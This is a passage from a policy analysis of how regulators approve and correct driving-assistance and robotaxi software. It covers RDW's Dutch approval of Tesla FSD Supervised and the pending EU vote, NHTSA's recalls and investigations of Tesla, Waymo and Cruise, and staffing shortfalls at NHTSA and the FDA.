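The vote also affects other carmakers. Once the Commission authorises an exemption, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same approach. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objects that this turns a decision about one product into a major policy decision, made in a committee that meets in private. In a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC asked for public discussions before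 any vote. That seems reasonable, although countries would still have to negotiate any change to Regulation 171 at the UN.

### RDW's tests

RDW examined FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its staff made over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars had driven with the system in Europe.

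Tesla tried to hurry the decision in November 2025 by urging people on X to contact RDW. RDW replied that Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements, and that it did not know whether the schedule would hold. According to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026), the agency asked Tesla's fans to stop calling. RDW approved the system on 10 April, three weeks after a target date of 20 March.

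According to The Next Web (2026), the approval covered software version 2026.3.6 on cars with Tesla's latest hardware. RDW warns that the European and US versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's US crashes and mileage are both weaker evidence of how safe the European system is. Tesla and RDW referred to "billions of kilometers" when they announced the approval, which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* took to mean worldwide data.

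### What RDW compared

RDW compared test cars that had FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that did not. This baseline was sensible because almost any new Tesla would seem safer than the average Dutch car, which is more than ten years old and lacks many modern safety features.

However, the drivers may have differed. RDW has not said who drove the test cars. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials, and they are probably more alert than an owner driving home from work. The routes and weather could have differed too.

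The test distance was also far too short to compare deaths. Around 700 people die on Dutch roads each year, and motor vehicles there drive roughly 140 billion kilometres a year, so there are about five deaths per billion kilometres. At that rate, 1.8 million kilometres of driving would result in an average of 0.009 deaths. RDW must have relied mainly on more common events, such as minor collisions or sudden braking, but it hasn't said which ones it counted.

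RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its data experts reviewed the company's statistical analysis. But the agency has not published the results of its test runs, the pass marks or the size of any difference between the two groups of cars, because it says manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. In August 2026, icar's Israeli news report *שותפי סוד נגד הציבור* described how the Dutch authorities had kept the approval documents from the public at Tesla's demand. The FDA's summary for IDx-DR gave the number of patients, the thresholds and the errors, but nobody outside the approval process has comparable figures for FSD Supervised.

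RDW also softened its public conclusion. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it strictly monitors the driver, and in June it called it "at least as safe". Neither statement shows whether the system is safer than an attentive person driving the same car without it.

The secrecy made a dispute over Tesla's statistics hard to settle. In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW figures suggesting the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the data misleading, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the disputed figures had "played no part" in RDW's assessment and refused to pause the approval. He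 said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament.

NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW relied partly on Tesla's data and also ran its own tests. Both statements can be true if RDW used Tesla's European test data and ignored its advertised statistics. RDW could show whether it did so by publishing the comparison.

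### The objections

ETSC asked RDW nine questions, including how the system detects a driver holding a phone and whether RDW had tested it at night. In June it urged ministers in other countries not to recognise the approval yet. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that no public evidence shows a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance features already required in the EU. The letter cites two US investigations of the American version and videos of Dutch cars crossing solid lane lines. It adds that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving these systems.

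ETSC's most serious concern is that drivers will rely on the system too much. People tend to watch a system less closely the better it drives, and RDW's argument that the system is safe depends on drivers watching it. A camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they have noticed a cyclist. ETSC wanted evidence from months of ordinary use, which RDW could not have had in April because no ordinary European drivers were using the system.

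Traficom pointed out that a driver who takes over must first put their hands on a wheel that may already be turning, and that some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. If this takes an extra half second, a car at 80 km/h travels another 11 metres. The agency was particularly concerned about icy roads and about overtaking where bends and hills block the view. Tesla warns in its manual that the system works less well on very curved roads.

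Traficom found that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, reacted faster in many situations and could cope with difficult weather. But a fast system can also make a mistake faster than the driver can correct it, so the driver has to anticipate errors.

Other regulators had similar worries. In emails that Reuters obtained through public records requests, officials in the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway discussed icy roads, the system's tendency to speed and ways drivers could get around its checks on phone use. The officials were also frustrated that Tesla was encouraging car owners to pressure them, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

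Some countries approved the system despite doubts. Estonia was concerned about speeding but reasoned that drivers remain responsible, and Denmark's road authority made a similar point about speed limits, according to Just Auto. But the Danish motoring association said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour (ETSC (2026)). Legal responsibility determines whom to blame after a crash but does little to prevent one if the driver has stopped paying attention, so it is a weak reason to approve a system whose main risk is inattention.

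### What 24 million kilometres can show

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres without what RDW considered a relevant incident. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such incidents is therefore one per 8 million kilometres, which is about 25 times the Dutch road death rate of about one per 200 million kilometres.

A system much more dangerous than the average Dutch vehicle could easily have produced the same record:

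| True death rate | Expected deaths in 24 million km | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch average | 0.12 | 89% |
| Three times the average | 0.36 | 70% |
| Ten times the average | 1.2 | 30% |

The cars would have to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the Dutch average. That would take over four and a half years at the pace of the first ten weeks. The comparison is rough because the Dutch average includes old cars, motorcycles, and cyclists who died without a motor vehicle being involved. A fair rate for new cars would be lower, so the test would take longer.

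The 24 million kilometres also average only about 600 per car, so in June most owners were still getting used to the system and were probably watching it closely. If overreliance builds up over months, this record would show little of it.

In November an RDW manager said the agency had not needed to intervene over any "relevant" incident since April. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) points out that this does not mean there were no incidents. RDW has not published a count of smaller events, and it presumably doesn't consider crossing a solid line relevant.

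The record still helps rule out a very high rate of serious crashes. If the system had caused one every million kilometres, RDW would almost certainly have seen several by June. For now, the agency also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. At the early pace, Dutch owners drive about 11 million kilometres a month with the system and 130 million a year, so monthly reports let RDW notice a problem after far fewer kilometres. However, the reports come from Tesla, and the public does not see them.

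### Updates and the speed limit

Tesla delivered the system as a software update to cars that people already owned. UN Regulation 156 governs such updates. The maker must run an update management system that authorities certify, and must determine whether each update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or ask for new tests. Otherwise the maker can release the update without asking the authority. Software identification numbers let inspectors check which approved version a car is running.

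This works well when engineers can tell which functions an update affects, but that is hard with a retrained end-to-end model. The day before the Dutch approval, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the coming version 15 would have ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, according to The Next Web. If Tesla wants to bring that version to Europe, RDW will have to decide how much of its 18-month examination to repeat. RDW does not seem to have published acceptance criteria for such an update, of the kind a change control plan sets for a medical device.

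The one major change that the public knows about was a much simpler one to the speed setting. Drivers could originally set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50 km/h. On 3 November RDW approved a maximum of 10%, or 55 km/h on the same street, as part of a set of changes Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. According to Jakobi, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h and get earlier warnings if they stop paying attention.

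The reason given for the 50% margin was that the system sometimes misreads speed limits. Without the margin, a car that misreads an 80 km/h limit as 50 would hold up traffic. But the driver can correct that by pressing the accelerator, while a car travelling at 75 km/h needs 2.25 times the braking distance of one travelling at 50. Traficom noted that the margin also allowed deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland. RDW should probably have insisted on the lower limit in April.

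RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or drives. It left the approval document unchanged and informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval by then, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). This was a proportionate response to a stricter limit on speed, but it shows little about how RDW would treat a retrained model.

The pressure for the lower limit came largely from other governments. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that Germany's transport ministry met Tesla in September and agreed on the 10% margin, and that it considered the old name misleading. Because Tesla needed votes from other countries, the product received a second review, which made it safer in at least one respect. The talks seem to have concentrated on things that ministers can easily understand,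 such as the name and the speed margin, and it is harder to negotiate over whether drivers stay alert after six months with the system.

### The vote on 15 December

Lithuania and Estonia were the first to follow the Dutch, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. Belgium and Denmark recognised the Dutch approval on 10 June. Finland recognised it on 10 November, after its long examination and a week after RDW approved the changes (EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026)). By late November, 12 EU countries including the Netherlands allowed the system, and Italy was the largest of them.

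The EU-wide decision has been slower. RDW first presented its case to the committee in May, in a private session that the organisers extended from 20 minutes to an hour, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). A vote expected in October did not take place. The next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December (The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026)). According to Tessier's *Tesla FSD* (2026), the draft agenda of 26 November was the first to mention a possible vote, which the committee could still postpone. Jakobi reports that the Commission was preparing a draft decision and that everyone involved thought further technical changes were needed first.

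EU-level approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had been one of the strongest critics of the speed and driver monitoring of Tesla's system, and had announced its own tests in September. On 4 December, its transport minister said France would vote in favour, and his ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

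If Germany, France and all 12 countries that already allow the system vote yes, Tesla will have 14 states, one short of the minimum. It can't count on all 12, because a country can recognise the approval at home without supporting it for the whole EU. In June, Estonia had not decided how it would vote.

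## Correcting driving software after release in the United States

Tesla needed the Dutch authority's approval before European drivers could use FSD Supervised. It had already been selling the system in the United States for years without needing approval, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, has no safety standard for software that drives a car, so its main power is to make a company correct a product that turns out to be dangerous.

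### Who needs permission first

Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so they require equipment such as windscreen wipers and mirrors. A company that wants to leave these out must first get an exemption. In 2020 NHTSA exempted up to 5,000 of Nuro's small delivery vehicles, which carry no people. A separate exemption programme covered only foreign-made vehicles until NHTSA decided in April 2025 to open it to American ones, according to ASA's *federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received that programme's first exemption for a US-built vehicle in August 2025.

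A robotaxi without a steering wheel needs federal permission, but a driverless Jaguar that has one does not, even if both cars run the same software.

California is the main exception. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering driverless cars to the public. The department can restrict or suspend a permit if the cars prove unsafe. A company generally has to apply again before using new kinds of road, but not before releasing each new software version. Driver-assistance systems don't need these permits because a human driver remains responsible.

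### What companies must report

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and treats the two kinds of system differently:

| | Driver assistance | Driverless systems |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle is towed away |
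| Report monthly | Nothing | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage |

Companies previously had one day to report serious crashes, which included those in which a vehicle was towed away, even when the car had only driver assistance. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

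The operator of a driverless car must report a crash that badly dents a parked van, but Tesla need not report the same damage if one of its cars causes it while a driver supervises. A simple count of reports therefore makes driverless cars look worse than driver assistance.

NHTSA also reads complaints from owners, and anyone can petition it to investigate. In October 2026, it was reviewing a petition, covering about 1,000 vehicles, that alleged Tesla's Robotaxis were speeding in school zones, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

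When NHTSA sees a possible pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for data. If the concern persists, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which its staff may reconstruct crashes, test vehicles and compare them with rival products. It can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. Companies usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders it. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query to check.

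### The Autopilot recall

Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the system in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside, and upgraded the evaluation in June 2022. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

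| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla drove into something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
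| The cause was unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 109 of them, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those crashes, and a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 500 feet in that time. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

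These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the checks did not ensure that drivers were watching the road. NHTSA also found that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. Rival systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed steering. Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched off its steering, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

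Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. It covered 2,031,220 cars, essentially every Tesla in the country with any version of Autopilot. Tesla sent the fix over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The fix had reached 94% of the cars by July 2024 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2025) and 98.8% by January 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). In recalls that require a garage visit, a quarter or more of the cars often never get repaired.

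### Did the update work?

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes of updated cars: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five cases of steering switched off by accident.

Tesla's remedy had five parts, including larger warnings and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's tests found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Another part let drivers switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever, so that accidentally cancelling the steering would also switch off the cruise control. This setting was optional on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off while driving. After releasing the remedy, Tesla also changed how the stricter attention checks worked.

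The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. Suppose, using an invented figure, that cars using Autopilot had 40 such crashes per billion miles before the recall. Twenty crashes would mean that the rate had halved if the updated cars had driven a billion miles, but that it was unchanged if they had driven 500 million.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, for cars with and without the remedy. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years later, the agency does not seem to have published a conclusion. The update reached most cars in a few months, so checking a software remedy can take far longer than delivering it.

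### Why crash counts are not crash rates

NHTSA's crash reports, like the FDA's reports on medical devices, do not show how much people use a product, because the Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA also warns that its data can include reports of the same crash from several companies.

Mileage alone would not be enough to compare companies' crash rates, since companies differ in how many crashes they hear about. Tesla receives crash data automatically, but mostly when an airbag or similar device goes off, while many rivals rely on customers to tell them. NHTSA found that 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's rate of airbag crashes with the national rate of police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas seem more than five times safer, even if they were no safer than other cars.

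Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system that drivers use mainly on motorways should have a lower crash rate than the average car. A fair comparison needs the same types of road, the same definition of a crash, and similar cars and drivers.

### The investigations of FSD

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's more ambitious system, FSD, in much the same way. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the system could break traffic laws at intersections, for example by driving straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2.88 million cars over similar behaviour, including running red lights and changing into the wrong lane. It was reviewing 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report published by Sina.

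Another investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, and part of the software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and to warn the driver in time. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million cars. When it moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million cars. Tesla kept changing the software during the 17 months of the first stage.

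Tesla's analysis found that a newer version of the warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA plans to check when Tesla released the newer version, how many cars have it and whether it works. The agency also suspects that Tesla has under-reported such crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

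NHTSA does not seem to have closed either investigation as of early December 2026, and neither has publicly led to a recall. In both the traffic-law and visibility cases, a driver was supposed to be watching, so Tesla can argue that the driver was at fault. The Autopilot findings weaken that argument, because a driver's inattention can be a foreseeable result of the design.

### When an update counts as a recall

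US companies can change their driving software without showing the new version to NHTSA. They must file a recall only if they are correcting a safety defect or a breach of a standard. Whether a change does this is partly a matter of judgement, and the company is the first to decide.

Tesla released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes without including them in the Autopilot recall. NHTSA had already raised both problems with the company. In a 2024 letter, the agency asked Tesla to justify leaving the updates out and to give the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each one.

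NHTSA does not require a recall for every fault. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners use a phone to bring their parked Tesla to them. Almost 2.6 million cars had the feature. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla had released six updates by then, and Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that NHTSA considered them adequate. The decision seems reasonable for minor collisions in car parks, though it leaves no recall record of what Tesla changed.

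### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and runs its whole fleet of driverless taxis. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses.

Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars were already designed to get out of the way of buses. An ordinary update dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. NHTSA had not reviewed the update, and no rule required it to.

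Waymo found the cause in October and decided on 30 October to send out a correction. It updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board did not decide to call this a recall until 2 December, and Waymo filed the report on 10 December. Although every vehicle had already been updated, the filing put the cause, the dates and 12 traffic citations on the public record.

The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November after Waymo had reported making the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

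One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator. A correction to the driving software could have prevented this only if it changed when the car relies on such an answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers set a low standard for comparison.

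On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update was supposedly complete. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations in total, and Atlanta's had recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That could mean later changes worked, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

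Here, too, the figure needed to calculate a failure rate is missing. NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, but the rate should be based on how often they met a stopped school bus. Waymo could count those encounters from its recordings.

### Back onto the freeway, and off again

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 show that a company can limit the danger quickly and still struggle to fix the fault.

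| Fault | Recall filed | Vehicles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | May | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones | June | 3,871 | No freeway driving, then new software |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | November | 4,488 | New software |

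Waymo's flood recall began with an incident on 20 April, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit and slowly drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted the fleet the same day but was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May, after they had driven into construction zones 13 times, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*). Its cars returned to freeways on 25 June.

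Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, without any collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in one of the autumn's incidents a car briefly used the hard shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. The June software may have reduced the rate of such incidents, since the fleet had grown, but it had not solved the problem.

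On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permits to ban driverless freeway driving, without waiting for a federal investigation. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 six days earlier. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and filed the two November recalls within days.

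The permit let California's DMV respond quickly and proportionately by banning the dangerous freeway driving while allowing the cars to continue on city streets. Inspectors can also check compliance with a freeway ban much more easily than they can check whether a new model recognizes every closed lane.

### The Cruise crash

Advance permission does not help much if the company withholds information. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

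Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The officials learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

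Cruise maintained that it had shown regulators the full video. A law firm it hired later found that its staff had tried to do so, but that poor internet connections had often interrupted playback. The staff knew about the dragging and did not point it out. This misled the officials, although it was somewhat less deliberate than hiding the video.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after this kind of collision. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes before release would cover enough miles to encounter such a crash by chance, though engineers could have simulated a person trapped under the car.

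Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA were also misleading because they left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The permit suspension came 22 days after the crash, but NHTSA had no permit to suspend, and the federal penalty took almost a year.

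### Who bears the early risk

This system's strengths are that it allows quick corrections and uses evidence from real roads. Waymo restricted its cars within hours of the flood incident and replaced the school-bus software across its fleet within three weeks of deciding to do so. Requiring approval for each version could have left the faulty one on the road longer.

Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths and injuries if the software drives better than people do. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At the average American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers covering two million miles a week would be involved in about 80 injuries a year. If Waymo cars prevented four in five of those injuries, a more cautious assumption than the company's figure, replacing the human drivers would prevent about 64 a year. This estimate is crude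 because city streets differ from the national average.

The argument against relying on corrections after release is that people get hurt while the evidence accumulates, including pedestrians and others who, unlike a robotaxi's passengers, did not choose the risk. In June 2026, a resident died when a Tesla hit a house in Texas. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*. NHTSA needs a pattern of incidents before it can make a strong case, and it depends on companies to report them honestly.

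Some of these faults could have been found in simulation. Stopped school buses are a common and predictable hazard, and requiring every release to pass a fixed set of simulated school bus stops would probably have caught the August 2025 fault.

Correction after release suits Waymo better than it suits Tesla. Waymo owns its cars, records what they do and can take them all off a type of road in a day. Tesla's systems also depend on millions of owners paying attention, which an update may not change much. NHTSA could ask both companies for mileage and a predicted reduction in incidents when they file a software recall, instead of requesting the figures by letter months later. It could then compare the remedy's results with the prediction.

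## The regulators' staff, expertise and test capacity

NHTSA's query into Tesla's Autopilot recall seems to still be open after more than two and a half years, about eight times the agency's target for such queries. The target was 120 days, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The audit suggests that a lack of staff only partly explains such delays.

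### NHTSA's investigators and automation office

NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations hardly changed. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, compared with 17 and four a year from 2018 to 2021. Of the 35 investigations that auditors sampled, 33 missed their targets.

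| | Target | Average, 2018–2019 sample | Average, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 days | None sampled |

Fifteen of the 35 were still open, so the final averages will be higher.

Staff blamed delays on limited resources and a large number of letters, but also on slow approval by managers, extensions for manufacturers and the time it took to word petition refusals tactfully. In one case the office agreed in April 2021 to give a manufacturer more time, but nobody drafted the memo recording this until October, a delay that more engineers would not have prevented. The number of investigations understates the office's work, because companies often agree to a recall before a formal investigation begins.

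NHTSA has lost about 30% of its staff since 2024. It reportedly had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Most of the departures had happened by July 2025, when Claims Journal (2025) gave a figure of 555. The agency does not plan to replace the employees who left. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* requests funding for the equivalent of 544 full-time employees.

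NHTSA's Office of Automation Safety, which works on policy for self-driving cars, had only four people at one point, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, gave that figure at a hearing but did not say how many people the office had before the staff cuts. At the same hearing, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith complained that "our automated driving office could fit in the McDonald's". NHTSA had said in June 2025 that it still had enough staff for all safety-critical work and was strengthening the office (Carrier Management, 2025). The office still had an acting director in January 2026.

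The defects office, not those four people, is responsible for investigating Tesla and Waymo. In *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026), the acting director mainly lists exemptions, crash reporting and rewriting standards that assume a human driver. Cantwell also said that NHTSA opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. That drop is consistent with a loss of investigators, but the administration's priorities changed at the same time. The inspector general issued no audits of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026 (DOT OIG, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2026), so there was no independent check on the effect of the cuts in that period.

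The wider Transportation Department has also struggled to build expertise. In December 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department had not fully assessed whether its staff had the skills to oversee automated technology. The department's Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence is meant to provide these skills across cars, trains and aircraft. Budget tables from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) and the year before show that the center's spending fell from $8 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. The administration expected it to spend $4 million in 2026 and nothing in 2027.

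NHTSA has a vehicle research center and ran its own tests of Teslas after the Autopilot update. It says it also researches simulation and methods of validating AI. But it has no agreed test of whether software drives well enough. The law requires any safety standard to have an objective, repeatable test, and NHTSA is still planning to ask the public how to design one, according to a regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that writing or changing a standard takes seven years on average (Morrison (2026), in *2026 SAE Conference Keynote*).

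### The FDA's reviewers

The FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence advises on software and AI, and its Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories develops ways to test devices. Neither normally runs a manufacturer's model on the FDA's own data before clearance, so reviewers depend on the manufacturer's tests.

Former officials estimated that the Trump administration dismissed about 700 FDA employees in February 2025, including more than 220 in the device center, or roughly 10% of the center's staff (Perrone, 2025, *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices*). The dismissals targeted people on probation, who had typically been there for less than two years, so they fell heavily on fields where the FDA had only recently started hiring, such as AI.

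About a week later, the FDA began calling device staff back, sometimes whole teams. Two of the three people dismissed from the digital health office returned, along with reviewers of AI imaging software, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. Troy Tazbaz, the director of the Digital Health Center of Excellence, had also left, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*.

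The device industry had lobbied for the reviewers' return. Its fees pay for more than half of the device program's $791 million budget, and in exchange the FDA promises to meet targets for fast, predictable reviews. The FDA's tobacco center runs entirely on industry fees, yet there was no similar effort to rehire its staff. Device reviewers were probably treated differently because device makers, who can't sell most new products without a review, wanted them back.

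Companies pay the FDA's fees whether or not it clears their products, so the fees don't buy clearance. But they do help the FDA more with reviewing new products than with finding faults in old ones. In the spring of 2026 the device center was on course to meet its review targets despite its losses, according to MedTech Dive. Yet even before the cuts, from 2020 to 2024, the FDA could not meet its three-month goal for closing recalls, and officials blamed a lack of resources (GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025)).

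FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review two to four million reports of harm or malfunction a year for devices of all kinds, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 every working day. That volume probably helps explain why makers identified the problem in 96% of the 3,934 recalls GAO examined and the FDA in only 4%.

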